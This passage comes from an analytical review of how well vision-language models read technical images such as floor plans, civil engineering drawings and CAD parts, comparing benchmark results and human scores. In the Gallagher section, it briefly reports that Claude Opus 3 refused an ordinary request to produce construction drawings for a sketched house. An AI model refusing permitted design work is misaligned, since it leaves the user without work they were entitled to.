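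In a further test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that fitted a wrong option, making that option the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They treat this as evidence that the models match pictures to familiar labels and don't really combine image and text, though they concede that the new images may be harder. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answer and scored close to zero. At about 50%, the new image correctly changed the model's answer on about half of the questions, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim, that the models ignore the images.

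Better test design makes it harder to score well without the images. *NeuroQA* (2026), a test on brain scans, balanced the answers and removed wording that gave them away. A model given only the text still scored 49.4%, against 39.5% for chance. That margin of about 10 points was the smallest among the medical tests the paper compared; the margin for MedBookVQA, built from medical textbooks, was 24 points. Clinicians scored 48.9% on a sample of 100 NeuroQA questions, so even with a modest margin, a model that sees no images can match an expert's score.

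### Knowledge in place of a diagram

Diagrams are closer to technical drawings than X-rays are. Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *CHIMERA*, tested 15 open models on diagrams from Wikipedia, which they chose because the models had probably met many of them in training. They looked for three shortcuts:

- Visual memorisation means remembering the picture itself. Chi and colleagues redrew each diagram as a plain network of labelled facts, which should be easier to read. The models did about 2 points better on the originals.
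- Knowledge recall means recognising the topic and answering from general knowledge. The models scored 80.6% on naming the parts of a diagram and 86% to 88% on harder questions about relations, background knowledge and reasoning. Chi and colleagues put this effect at about 5%.
- The "Clever Hans" shortcut, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's face, means picking up cues from the wording. With a blank image, the models still did well on the naming questions, and some nearly matched their usual scores. Chi and colleagues put this effect at about 15%.

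The evidence for the first two is weak. A network drawn by software may be harder to read than a diagram that somebody designed. The naming questions may also be harder than the others, because models scored lowest on them (89.5%, against 90% to 93%) even when they received the content as sentences instead of an image. That difference in difficulty accounts for about a third of the supposed knowledge effect. The blank-image test is much more convincing, especially since Chi and colleagues had already removed questions that their annotating model could answer without the diagram. The paper is inconsistent on whether larger models rely more on recalled knowledge, though its figures for the Qwen family suggest that these models rely on it less.

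Hou, Giledereli and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?* by asking six models about the things in a diagram and the relations between them, using both real and artificial diagrams. The models identified things accurately but were notably poor at relations. Hou and colleagues conclude that decent scores on diagrams come largely from background knowledge. For example, a model that knows owls eat mice can answer a question about a food web without following the arrow.

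The two papers share authors, but their results seem to conflict about which part is hard, since naming was the weak point in CHIMERA. Both results could hold if the relations in Wikipedia's diagrams are mostly facts that models already know. In that case, the result from Hou and colleagues is more worrying for engineering, because the facts in a drawing, such as which valve a particular pipe feeds, are hardly ever common knowledge.

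### Exams that test knowledge on purpose

One reply is that an exam like MMMU is supposed to test knowledge as well as sight. Nobody would mark down a doctor for diagnosing a disease from the case history without needing the scan. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) make a mild version of this point in *HumanSightBench*, although their benchmark tests sight alone. They call mixed exams crucial because real applications need several abilities at once. Their only objection is that such exams make it hard to tell which ability failed.

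Asadi and colleagues answer that a model should ask for a missing image, and that the makers of these tests present them as measures of visual understanding. The first point is right as a standard for safe behaviour but is irrelevant to whether the exam is fair. The second is stronger, because a mixed exam's score shouldn't be reported as a measure of vision, even when the exam is a good test of useful work.

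The reply is also weaker for drawings than for medicine. Knowledge of typical buildings helps a model read a plan, just as it helps an architect. But people consult a plan mostly to learn what is particular to that building, and a model that fills in the typical answer will get those details wrong.

### Simple visual tasks

The second kind of evidence comes from tests that don't rely on knowledge. *Vision Language Models Are Blind*, a 2024 paper, asked models simple questions such as whether two circles overlap and how many times two lines cross. BLINK, a benchmark from the same year, turned classic computer vision problems into questions that people answer correctly 95.7% of the time, and the leading models scored far lower.

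BabyVision continued this line of work in January 2026. Its 388 questions cover 22 kinds of task. Adults scored 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%. Several of the tasks resemble parts of drawing reading:

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following lines through crossings | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 0.0 |
| Tracing a route on a metro map | 91.7 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 5.6 |
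| Choosing the right view of a solid | 93.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 19.8 |
| Counting blocks in a stack | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 9.1 |

Chen and colleagues think the models turn shapes into words too early. A person compares two outlines directly, while a model describes each one ("a narrow neck", "a shoulder on the right") and compares the descriptions, which leave out the exact contour. A model that traces a line as a series of instructions tends to switch to another line where the two cross. This is a plausible reading of the models' written reasoning, but that reasoning may not reflect how the models reached their answers.

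The paper's abstract says that even three-year-olds solve these tasks effortlessly, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The children, 20 in each age group and all from one school, took only 20 of the questions. Most models scored below the three-year-olds, but Gemini 3 Pro scored above them and about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

Newer models, Qwen3.8-27B among them, have since done much better on BabyVision. In September, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, compared six leading models with published human scores on a wide range of visual skills. These are some of their results:

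| Skill | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 98.0 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 93.8 |
| Documents and charts | 89.3 | 92.8 | 91.7 | 89.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 95.8 | 96.0 | 79.3 | 84.2 |
| Reasoning in 3D and across views | 94.1 | 89.6 | 75.2 | 66.8 |
| Telling similar things apart | 96.5 | 86.1 | 70.0 | 69.5 |
| Counting | 94.0 | 82.7 | 69.6 | 78.5 |

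All three models read documents at least as well as people but are worse at counting and at telling similar things apart, which is the pattern the critics describe. However, GPT-6 Astra is close to people on most of these skills, and "blind" no longer describes it fairly. Rasheed and colleagues chose tests on which current models still had room to improve, which makes the models look worse than an average test would. They also group BLINK, BabyVision and the "blind" test with other tests without reporting separate scores, so the table doesn't show whether models still have trouble with overlapping circles.

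HumanSightBench, published in November 2026, is the hardest of these tests for models. Su and colleagues kept a question only if three ordinary people all answered it correctly and nobody could answer it from the text. They then removed the questions that models had mastered. GPT-6 Astra did best with 65.6%, ahead of Qwen3.8-Max with 63.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which does very well on MMMU Pro, scored 37.2%. No model scored above 27.5% on counting.

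These figures can overstate the models' accuracy because a question counts as solved if any of three attempts is right. If the attempts are independent, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on a single attempt could be as low as 30%, since 1 − 0.7³ is about 66%. But the benchmark also makes the models look worse, because it includes only questions that they tend to get wrong, while people score 100% by construction. That is why the best counting score can be so low here even though the newest models do very well on Roboflow's counting test. The benchmark shows that the best models still get some easy questions wrong, but Su and colleagues warn against using it to estimate how common such errors are.

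In one of its examples, a speech bubble contains the misspelt word "cirto". Four models, asked three times each to copy the text, all answered "Grito", the Spanish word for a shout. A model that replaces the printed word with one that fits the context could also change an unusual dimension on a drawing to the standard one.

Two other recent studies looked at why models fail. *TuringSpace* and *Humanity's Sixth Sense* both put perception first:

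- *TuringSpace* (2026) set models interactive puzzles of the kind that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon 153. Misreading the screen caused 57.1% of all failures, and clumsy use of the controls only 7.4%. In one case a model straightened a crooked photo, checked it, judged it level and submitted it 3 degrees off.
- *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on tasks of everyday visual judgement. It attributes 53% to perception, 41% to missing what the image only implies, and 5% to faulty abstract reasoning.

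Such labels are partly a matter of judgement, and "perception" in the second study includes estimating whether one object would fit inside another. Still, few of the errors are errors of logic. Extra thinking would probably not help much if the model has already misread the scene.

### What this would mean for a drawing

The three explanations lead to different expectations about the same floor plan. If Kondratenko and colleagues are right, a model fails because it doesn't know what an arc in a wall means. It should do well on plain shapes and improve once it has learned the symbols.

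If models answer mostly from the text and prior knowledge, their errors should lean towards what is typical. A model would report two bedrooms for a flat that unusually has three, and its door count wouldn't change if someone erased a door from the plan. It would score well on standard housing and poorly on unusual buildings, even if the plans used identical symbols. The formula from Ahmed and colleagues suggests that the risk is greater for bedrooms than for doors, because the number of doors is harder to guess and so the plan adds more information. Running the AECV-Bench questions without the plans would directly measure how well models can answer without seeing them.

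If models see fine detail badly, they will misread drawings even if they have learned the symbols. They should lose track of a dimension's extension lines where other lines cross them, and fail more on crowded sheets than on sparse ones, while still reading the printed notes almost perfectly. A model's score on basic vision should also predict its score on drawings better than an exam score does.

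There's a hint of this last pattern in results from January 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked in that order, with wide gaps, on both BabyVision and the door counts in AECV-Bench. On bedrooms, which a model can count by reading labels or partly guess, all three scored within two points of each other. Three models are far too few to establish the pattern, and a generally better model might lead on both tests for unrelated reasons. The dot-counting results are also evidence against it. But the discs in that test don't touch anything, whereas a door is a thin arc attached to a wall, often with furniture or a dimension line close by. Poor sight and unfamiliar symbols could easily both contribute to errors on the same door.

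## The case that general progress is closing the gap

A third view is that the failures are temporary. Photographs and documents are far more common than drawings, so models learned to handle them first, but nothing about symbols or fine lines prevents models from learning to read drawings too. If this is right, the low door counts from January 2026 reflect the limits of the models available then, and stronger general models will remove most of the errors.

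Laboratories come close to taking this position when they announce new models. In a December 2025 announcement, Google called Gemini 3 Pro a "generational leap from simple recognition to true visual and spatial reasoning". This was premature for drawings. A month later, the model miscounted the doors on most of the floor plans in AECV-Bench. Google also cited record scores on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, but the model could answer many of the questions in those tests without the images.

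Gallagher (2026), an architect, makes the case more directly in *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*, arguing that his profession is about to move from making drawings to supervising models that make them. Neither he nor Google claims that every error on technical images will disappear without special training. That stronger claim is an inference from how fast scores rose during 2026.

### The change between generations in 2026

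OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares the two models on a long list of tests. Three of them involve reading images closely, and the last row of the table below is a composite of general benchmarks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing string quartets from the score (0 to 1) | 0.19 | 0.84 |
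| BenchCAD, writing code for CAD parts | 83.3% | 95.9% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro, finding an item on a screenshot | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 |

The music result is probably the best evidence in this list for the lag view. In July a model could hardly transcribe a quartet, and in September its successor got most of it right. A musical score is a technical image in the full sense, because the height of a note on five thin lines gives its pitch, its shape gives its length, and a sign at the start of the line changes notes much further along.

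If models read technical images better simply because they improved at everything, the general index in the last row should also have risen, but it barely moved. The index may just be a poor summary, since other scores rose a lot, including several for coding and computer use. Still, the gain looks more like vision catching up than a by-product of general intelligence. OpenAI also mentions "targeted training for professional environments", which may have included images like these. OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, published in November, states that the company is teaching its models engineering work, including preparing drawings, so future gains on drawings will be even harder to credit to general progress.

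The previous step, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, was also large. Skalski (2026), in *GPT 5.6 Sol is the best "vision" model OpenAI ever released*, reports tests by Roboflow, a company that sells computer vision tools. The score for drawing boxes around objects rose from 13.8 to 46.2, and the score for counting them from 64.9% to 73.0%. In a few images, though, GPT-5.6 Sol put its boxes in neat rows that had nothing to do with the objects. OpenAI confirmed that the model becomes less stable on images of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels or more, and many drawing sheets are larger than that. Some of this model's errors on drawings may therefore come from a fault in handling big images, and fixing it would look like a sudden improvement in reading drawings.

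High scores can also drop again when a test gets harder. *BenchCAD* includes a task in which a model sees four views of a part and writes code to build it, and the score depends on how much the resulting shape overlaps the original. In OpenAI's comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3% on BenchCAD, with some modifications to the test. Stevenson's *BenchCAD's Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (2026) reports that the same model scored only 0.444 with tools on version 2.1, which includes assemblies and circuit boards. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 0.835 on version 2.1 with tools and 0.754 in the standard configuration. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, so they don't show how much harder version 2.1 is, but Fable 5.2's gain over Fable 5.1 on that version is real. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)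 also reports that Fable 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

Gallagher's own test covers a longer period. He gave 13 models his rough sketches of a simple house and a full set of construction drawings for a different house, and had them draw a full set for the sketched house. Claude Opus 3, from 2024, refused. Most models from 2025 and early 2026 produced cartoonish drawings. Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September 2026, produced a set that he considers good enough for a building permit.

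He gave that model the most help, including two rounds of marked-up sheets, and gave the weakest models none, so the finished sets exaggerate the difference between them. His comparison of front elevations is fairer because it shows Opus 5.5's first draft, which was the only one with the correct roof shape. No model from before September drew the floor plans without serious layout errors. But Grok 4.7 also came out in September and did badly, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee good drawings.

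### Reading civil engineering drawings

Gallagher's evidence comes from one house, assessed by one judge. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is a much larger test based on drawings from real infrastructure projects. In its three parts, models answer questions about drawings, rebuild printed pages as CAD files, and design new pages.

The questions concentrate on binding. One concerns a barrier at the edge of a bridge, where several anchors hold a steel cover plate. The model has to find the vertical distances from the top of the road surface to the anchors on the side of the plate, leaving out the one on top. The right options are 120, 350, 520 and 750 mm, and the wrong ones are 230 and 900. Since 230 is the difference between 120 and 350, a model that picks it has probably measured from one anchor to the next instead of from the road. Zheng and colleagues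 based every wrong option on a specific mistake that the drawing rules out.

Each question has six options, of which one to four are correct, and a model must choose exactly the right set. There are 6 + 15 + 20 + 15 = 56 possible sets, so a random guess is right about 1.8% of the time. A program compares the chosen letters with the correct ones, so no model judge is needed. A language model drafted the questions, a second one checked them, and three civil engineers reviewed every item against its drawing.

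These are the results, in percent, on the 1,800 questions that concern a single sheet:

| Type of question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table: finding an entry in a schedule | 95.7 | 98.4 | 87.2 | 75.4 |
| Instance: choosing among similar objects | 94.2 | 91.9 | 71.7 | 60.2 |
| Datum: knowing where a measurement starts | 94.5 | 91.3 | 71.9 | 48.1 |
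| Cross-view: matching one view with another | 92.5 | 89.7 | 67.4 | 51.9 |
| View: using the right view or section | 87.8 | 85.7 | 76.9 | 57.1 |
| Scope: knowing what a number covers | 87.0 | 85.9 | 62.8 | 52.1 |
| All questions | 93.3 | 91.5 | 72.2 | 58.2 |

Tables were the easiest type for all seven models in the study, as Kondratenko and colleagues would expect, since looking up a value in a table is close to reading a document. But the gap between tables and a model's weakest type is 27 points for Qwen3.8-27B, 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9 for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's users therefore have much less reason to worry that a model that reads documents well will fail on the rest of the sheet.

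This gap has narrowed partly because all scores are approaching 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol got 12.8% of table questions and 37.2% of scope questions wrong, while Astra got 4.3% and 13.0% wrong. Both error rates fell by about two thirds, so scope questions are still about three times as error-prone as table questions. Errors on datum questions, which depend on a typical drawing convention (knowing where a dimension starts), fell faster, from 28.1% to 5.5%. Errors on view questions only halved. General progress therefore seems to help with some drawing conventions more than others.

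The results also weaken the harsher view that models answer from the text and their background knowledge. Zheng and colleagues gave three models 122 of the questions without any drawing. Astra got 11.5% right, compared with 95.9% when it had the printed page. That is above chance, so the options contain some clues to the answers, but far fewer than the questions on MMMU-Pro do.

Unlike AECV-Bench, CivilCADBench also tests reading across several drawings. For 330 questions, models first received the relevant pages plus two similar-looking decoys. They then had to find the relevant pages themselves in a set of about 30. Astra's accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.1% to 94.5%, while the small Qwen3.5-9B's fell from 40.0% to 8.2%.

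One of Astra's remaining errors was in counting the trees in the central strip of a road. Two sheets overlapped slightly, so the last group of four trees on one sheet appeared again on the next. The correct total was (3 + 4 − 1) × 4 = 24. When Astra had to search the whole set, it opened every relevant page and correctly identified the repeated group in a separate check question, but it still answered 28. It had read the drawings correctly but failed to combine the information.

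It is uncertain how far these scores carry over to other drawings. The pages are clean plots, without the stains, handwriting and skewed scans of an old archive, and they all come from civil engineering. The multiple-choice format also makes the questions easier, because a model can check six given numbers instead of producing its own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.2% here but only 52.65% on the open-ended questions of LED-BENCH. Li and colleagues didn't test Astra on LED-BENCH. There are no scores from human engineers for comparison.

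The study also covers a narrow range of models. Three of the seven come from OpenAI, and the other four are open models from Chinese developers. The study doesn't include any Google or Anthropic models, or the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. So the evidence that the best models can read such drawings well comes from two GPT-6 models made by one company.

### Layers, which a print doesn't show

CAD software stores a drawing as a list of lines, arcs, texts and dimensions, and assigns each to a named layer, such as "reinforcement" or "structure outline". An engineer can then hide or change all the reinforcing bars at once. In the files that Zheng and colleagues used, each line has its own thickness and dash pattern, so the layer has no effect on the print. Someone could move every bar onto the outline layer and print exactly the same page, so even a model with perfect vision could not recover the layer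 directly from the image.

Putting each line of a drawing on the right layer requires understanding what the line represents. An engineer who sees a row of evenly spaced lines inside a concrete section knows that they are reinforcing bars and puts them on the layer for bars. Zheng and colleagues tested whether models could do this with 232 printed pages of bridge and tunnel drawings, half of which had more than 523 elements. A model had to write code that rebuilt each page as an editable file, using nine layers whose names it was given. It could preview its work before submitting.

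| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in the right place (F1) | 95.5 | 66.0 | 82.4 |
| Lines in the right place and on the right layer (F1) | 59.9 | 40.8 | 70.8 |
| Second score as a share of the first | 63% | 62% | 86% |

Astra traces lines almost perfectly, to within a millimetre, but often puts them on the wrong layer. On one drawing of a bridge pier, it scored 100 for geometry and 12 for layers. The last row is some evidence against the lag view, because tracing improved by nearly 30 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, while the share of that accuracy that remains when lines must also be on the right layer stayed the same. GLM-5.3-Flash, a much weaker reader of drawings, did considerably better on this measure. OpenAI's changes between July and September seem to have helped the model see lines but not work out what they are for.

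Some of these errors may be differences of opinion. In one run, a model put a centre line and a small slope triangle on the layer for symbols, while the designers had put them on the layers for centre lines and dimensions. A drafter from another office might also have put the triangle under symbols. Without scores for human drafters, it's hard to tell how much of the missing 40 points is real failure. GLM scored 70.8 from the same prints, so a model can do at least somewhat better.

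Astra's overall score of 91.2 for rebuilding a page hides most of this problem. It is also hard to reconcile with the component scores, because Astra's averages for geometry, layers, text and dimensions give at most about 84 under the published weights. The difference may arise because Zheng and colleagues leave layers out of the score on pages that their list of layer names doesn't cover. The component scores are safer to use than the overall score.

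### Designing a new page

In the last part of CivilCADBench, the model gets an existing page as a CAD file, images of the other pages in the set, and a change to the design. In one of the 19 tasks, a concrete slab is widened from 325 cm to 350 cm. The model must redraw the page, updating every value that depends on the width and leaving the others unchanged.

Astra wrote 47.9% of the changed values correctly, left 18% at their old value, and got the remaining 34% wrong or omitted them. GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well, with 49.1% correct, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 40.3%. With so few tasks, the 8-point gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra could easily be chance. It is also small next to the 21-point gain in answering questions.

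The values are hard to get right because they depend on each other. Suppose the slab has a reinforcing bar every 12.5 cm, including one at each edge. The old slab has 325 ÷ 12.5 + 1 = 27 bars and the new one has 29. If a model writes 28 for the new slab, the total length of steel, the weight in the bar schedule and the grand total in the materials table will also be wrong. Totals that combine several kinds of bar are especially prone to error. If a model gets each of four bar lengths right 85% of the time, independently, it gets their sum right only about 52% of the time.

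Something like this happened in a task about an abutment cap, the concrete beam on which the end of a bridge rests. Astra recalculated two kinds of bar correctly but treated a skewed cap as a rectangle, so it made a third kind 7,902 mm long instead of 8,712 mm. It didn't update a fourth. Every total on the page was wrong. A model can therefore get half of the changed values wrong without doing half of its calculations badly, though the distinction matters little to an engineer who orders steel from the total.

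Astra got 58.1 on the overall page score, which also counts everything that should stay the same. Returning the old page unchanged would have scored 64.1, even though that copy gets none of the changed values right and would lead to a slab of the wrong width. The comparison mostly shows a weakness of the page score, which favors making few changes. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the copy by one point, largely because it left more of the page alone.

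These failures also have limited bearing on vision. The model could read the values directly from the old page's CAD file, and it usually identified which ones to replace. Its errors were mostly in the calculation.

### Reading a drawing and producing one

Skill at reading drawings seems to predict skill at producing them better than Zheng and colleagues conclude. Across all seven models, the rankings for the two skills agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.82, and the same models come first, second and last on both. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reading skill predicts little, citing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which answered fewer single-sheet questions than GPT-5.6 Sol (60.4% against 72.2%) but rebuilt pages much better (81.3 against 59.8). However, DeepSeek took an average of 256 steps per page, compared with 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the extra steps may explain a good deal of its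 advantage.

A narrower claim, that a model can be excellent at reading technical images and still be unreliable at producing them, is easier to defend. Astra is the clearest case. Its score for rebuilding a page fell by only 3.4 points on average when the page was part of a set, but some pages' scores fell much further. One abutment page scored 98.2 alone and 76.7 in a set of 13, where Astra turned most of the dimensions into loose lines that an engineer couldn't edit as dimensions.

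Results for mechanical parts are similar. In an October case study, *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave Astra eight sets of engineering drawings and had it model the parts in 3D. In six cases, all the parts were valid solids, meaning closed shapes that don't cut through themselves. Three of the eight cases involved several parts that had to fit together. One of these assemblies worked, one had overlapping parts, and one couldn't be put together because of missing features and wrong dimensions. Each case took between 25 and 68 minutes.

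The same model scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, and the two results are compatible. A groove half a millimetre too narrow barely changes a part's volume, so it hardly lowers a score based on overlapping shapes, but the matching part won't slide in. Eight cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest that scores for overall shape can overstate how useful the parts are.

Zou and colleagues also tested Astra without requiring it to read drawings. They gave it exact three-dimensional files of 11 finished parts and assemblies and had it rebuild them so that an engineer could change their dimensions. Five of the 11 rebuilt models contained invalid solids. The researchers made ten changes to each of the other six, and 52 of the 60 changes worked (87%). If the five invalid models count as failing all their changes, the rate falls to 47%. In one failure, the researchers made a housing deeper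 and the added material sealed the openings of its holes, because Astra hadn't made the holes depend on the depth.

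## Whether general scores predict scores on technical images

A general benchmark can mislead in two ways. It can overstate skill, so that a model with an excellent score is poor at reading drawings. It can also rank models in the wrong order, so that the higher-scoring of two models is the worse one at drawings. A test can have one fault without the other. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 on a general exam and 60, 50 and 40 on drawings. The general exam overstates how well all three read drawings, but it still ranks them correctly, so it could be used to pick the best one.

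A firm deciding whether to use a model's answers unchecked needs to know how accurately the model reads technical images. If the firm will check every answer and only wants the best model available, it just needs to know how the models rank on those images.

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, because 80% on one and 50% on another may only mean that the second has harder questions. Scores from people who took the same tests make the comparison more meaningful, and one benchmark of construction drawings includes human scores for several levels of experience.

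### Drawings, students and engineers

*DrawingVQA* (Jung, Fu and Golparvar-Fard, 2026) contains 92 questions about 33 structural drawings of the kind builders work from. The drawings come from private projects, and the team wrote the questions in late 2025, so models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

The questions have three levels. Perceptual questions are about something visible, such as the date of issue or the number of footings along a grid line. Contextual questions require connecting parts of a sheet, for instance by following a section tag to the right detail drawing. Expert questions usually take several steps. For example, to calculate the height of the bottom of one footing, the reader has to find the height of its top on the plan (728 feet 5 inches), look up its thickness in a schedule (2 feet) and subtract.

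These are some of the results, in percent:

| | All questions | Perceptual | Contextual | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.2 | 25.8 | 17.7 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o | 48.9 | 61.3 | 44.1 | 40.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.6 | 64.5 | 64.7 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.7 | 48.4 | 79.4 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.7 | 80.6 | 76.5 | 55.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.2 | 80.6 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Undergraduates | 62.8 | 71.8 | 70.2 | 53.8 |
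| Young professionals | 78.2 | 85.4 | 76.6 | 68.8 |
| Professionals | 94.9 | 90.0 | 85.0 | 93.3 |

All the models date from November 2025 or earlier. Gemini 3 Pro answered five more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro, four of them expert questions. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better on expert questions than random guessing, though the random guesses were probably luckier than average.

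The human scores come from 52 people in civil engineering or construction management. Each had 20 minutes to answer 20 of the questions without internet access. The young professionals, who include graduate students, had at most two years of experience, and the professionals had at least three. The professionals' overall score looks too high, because it exceeds their score at every depth. Weighting their score at each depth by the number of questions gives about 89% overall, which would put Gemini 3 Pro 12 points behind them instead of 18.

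Gemini 3 Pro almost matches the young professionals overall, but its strengths are different. It scored 33.3% on quantity take-off (counting and measuring parts for a cost estimate), compared with their 83.7%. On compliance with codes and specifications, it scored 85.7% and they scored 62.5%. These categories have only 12 and 7 questions, so the exact scores are unreliable. But the take-off gap is large, and it is consistent with the poor door counts in AECV-Bench.

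*DrawingVQA* contrasts GPT-4o's score of 48.9% with the nearly 90% it says the model scored on construction certification exams in earlier research. The study it cites, *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives GPT-4o's average as 82% in its abstract. Only 9 of the study's 689 questions refer to a figure, and GPT-4o got about 40% of those right. The exam result is therefore a reason not to infer skill with drawings from knowledge of construction, but with so few questions about figures, it can't show that tests with images overstate that skill.

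### What the models used

Without the drawings in DrawingVQA, GPT-4o scored 31.5%, only 4 points above random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.7% with the drawings and 37.0% without them, a difference of about 35 points. In the tests by Asadi and colleagues, the images in MMMU-Pro raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 18 points. DrawingVQA therefore seems to be a much better test of whether a model uses the image.

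The models still sometimes answer from prior knowledge rather than from the drawing. In one trial, Jung and colleagues removed the small circle that means "weld all around" from a detail of a slab anchor. Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose "weld all around", which is how builders normally weld such anchors. This is what the harsher critics would predict, but it is only one example.

Cutting the resolution from 100 to 25 pixels per inch lowered the average score of eight models only from 55.7% to 50.8%. A typical full sheet is 4,800 by 3,600 pixels at the higher resolution and has a sixteenth as many pixels at the lower one. At the lower resolution, letters an eighth of an inch high would be about three pixels tall, too small to read. This doesn't show that fine print is unimportant, because some questions came with a close-up that didn't shrink with the sheet, and some of the correct answers must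 have been guesses.

Jung and colleagues also gave six models the full sheets as PDF files, which contain the text in machine-readable form. GPT-4o and o3 each gained 5.4 points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 15.2 and none of the others improved. Models often failed to count the columns along grid line Q, even though the letter Q was available as text, because they had difficulty connecting the label to the right line, which is a failure of binding.

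### Reading questions were no easier

If models read text well but interpret symbols badly, they should do better on questions that involve reading. Jung and colleagues tagged each question with the skills it needs, and the percentages imply that 76 of the 92 questions are tagged for text reading. Gemini 3 Pro got 80% of those right and 63% of the other 16. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, with 63% on the reading questions and 81% on the rest. The seven proprietary models together averaged about 62% on both groups.

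This is weak evidence against the simple view that models can handle reading but not symbols, because the tag means only that a question involves some reading. The footing question has the tag, for example, although reading the two numbers is the easy part.

The results are closer to what Kondratenko and colleagues would expect when the questions are sorted by type of task. The same seven models averaged 74% on administrative questions, such as those about dates and sheet titles, 52% on identifying building elements and their symbols, and 33% on quantity take-off. The professionals scored only 46.7% on administrative questions, less than GPT-4o. Title blocks are probably not that hard for people who read them for a living, so I suspect ambiguous questions or the time limit lowered their score.

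### A rank correlation by hand

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the same models. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, give the usual formula:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. A value of 1 means the two tests rank the models in the same order, 0 means the rankings have no relation, and −1 means the order is reversed.

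Many of the models in DrawingVQA also have published MMMU scores, including the five used as an example here. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the scores for four of them, and *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) gives the score for GPT-4o.

| Model | MMMU (rank) | DrawingVQA (rank) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7 (1) | 71.7 (1) | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7 (2) | 66.3 (2) | 0 |
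| Qwen3-VL-32B | 76.0 (3) | 58.7 (3) | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 74.2 (4) | 47.8 (5) | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1 (5) | 48.9 (4) | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9. The two rankings differ only in the order of the last two models, which are one question apart on DrawingVQA.

These models rank in almost the same order on MMMU and DrawingVQA, but MMMU overstates how well they read drawings. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored within the range of human experts on MMMU, but between the undergraduates and the young professionals on DrawingVQA. The gap between the highest and lowest model scores is also nearly twice as large on DrawingVQA, at 24 points compared with 13 on MMMU.

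With only five models, the result shows little more than that the two orders are probably related. Of the 120 possible orders, 5 agree at least this well, so unrelated orders would produce such a result about 4% of the time. By the usual approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.99. The result also depends heavily on the two Gemini models, which lead on both tests, and ρ is 0.5 without them.

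The MMMU scores are also not fully comparable, because Gemini's come from runs with extended reasoning and Qwen's don't. In addition, DrawingVQA's list of model versions swaps Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. The error may be only in the list, but if their scores are swapped too, ρ falls to 0.8.

DocVQA would be a poor substitute for MMMU in this calculation because strong models score so close to its maximum that a few misread words could change their ranking.

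DrawingVQA also has some hints that models rank out of the expected order. Qwen3-VL-8B beat the larger Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B by 5.5 points, and the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 tied with the 38-billion one. But 5.5 points is only five questions, and shuffling the answer options changed some models' scores by more than that.

There are similar hints elsewhere. GLM-4.6V, an open model, scored above GPT-5 on the mechanical drawings in MechVQA. Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores in the tests by Li and colleagues are uneven across engineering disciplines, so there may be no single correct ranking of models on technical images.

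### How far other benchmarks agree

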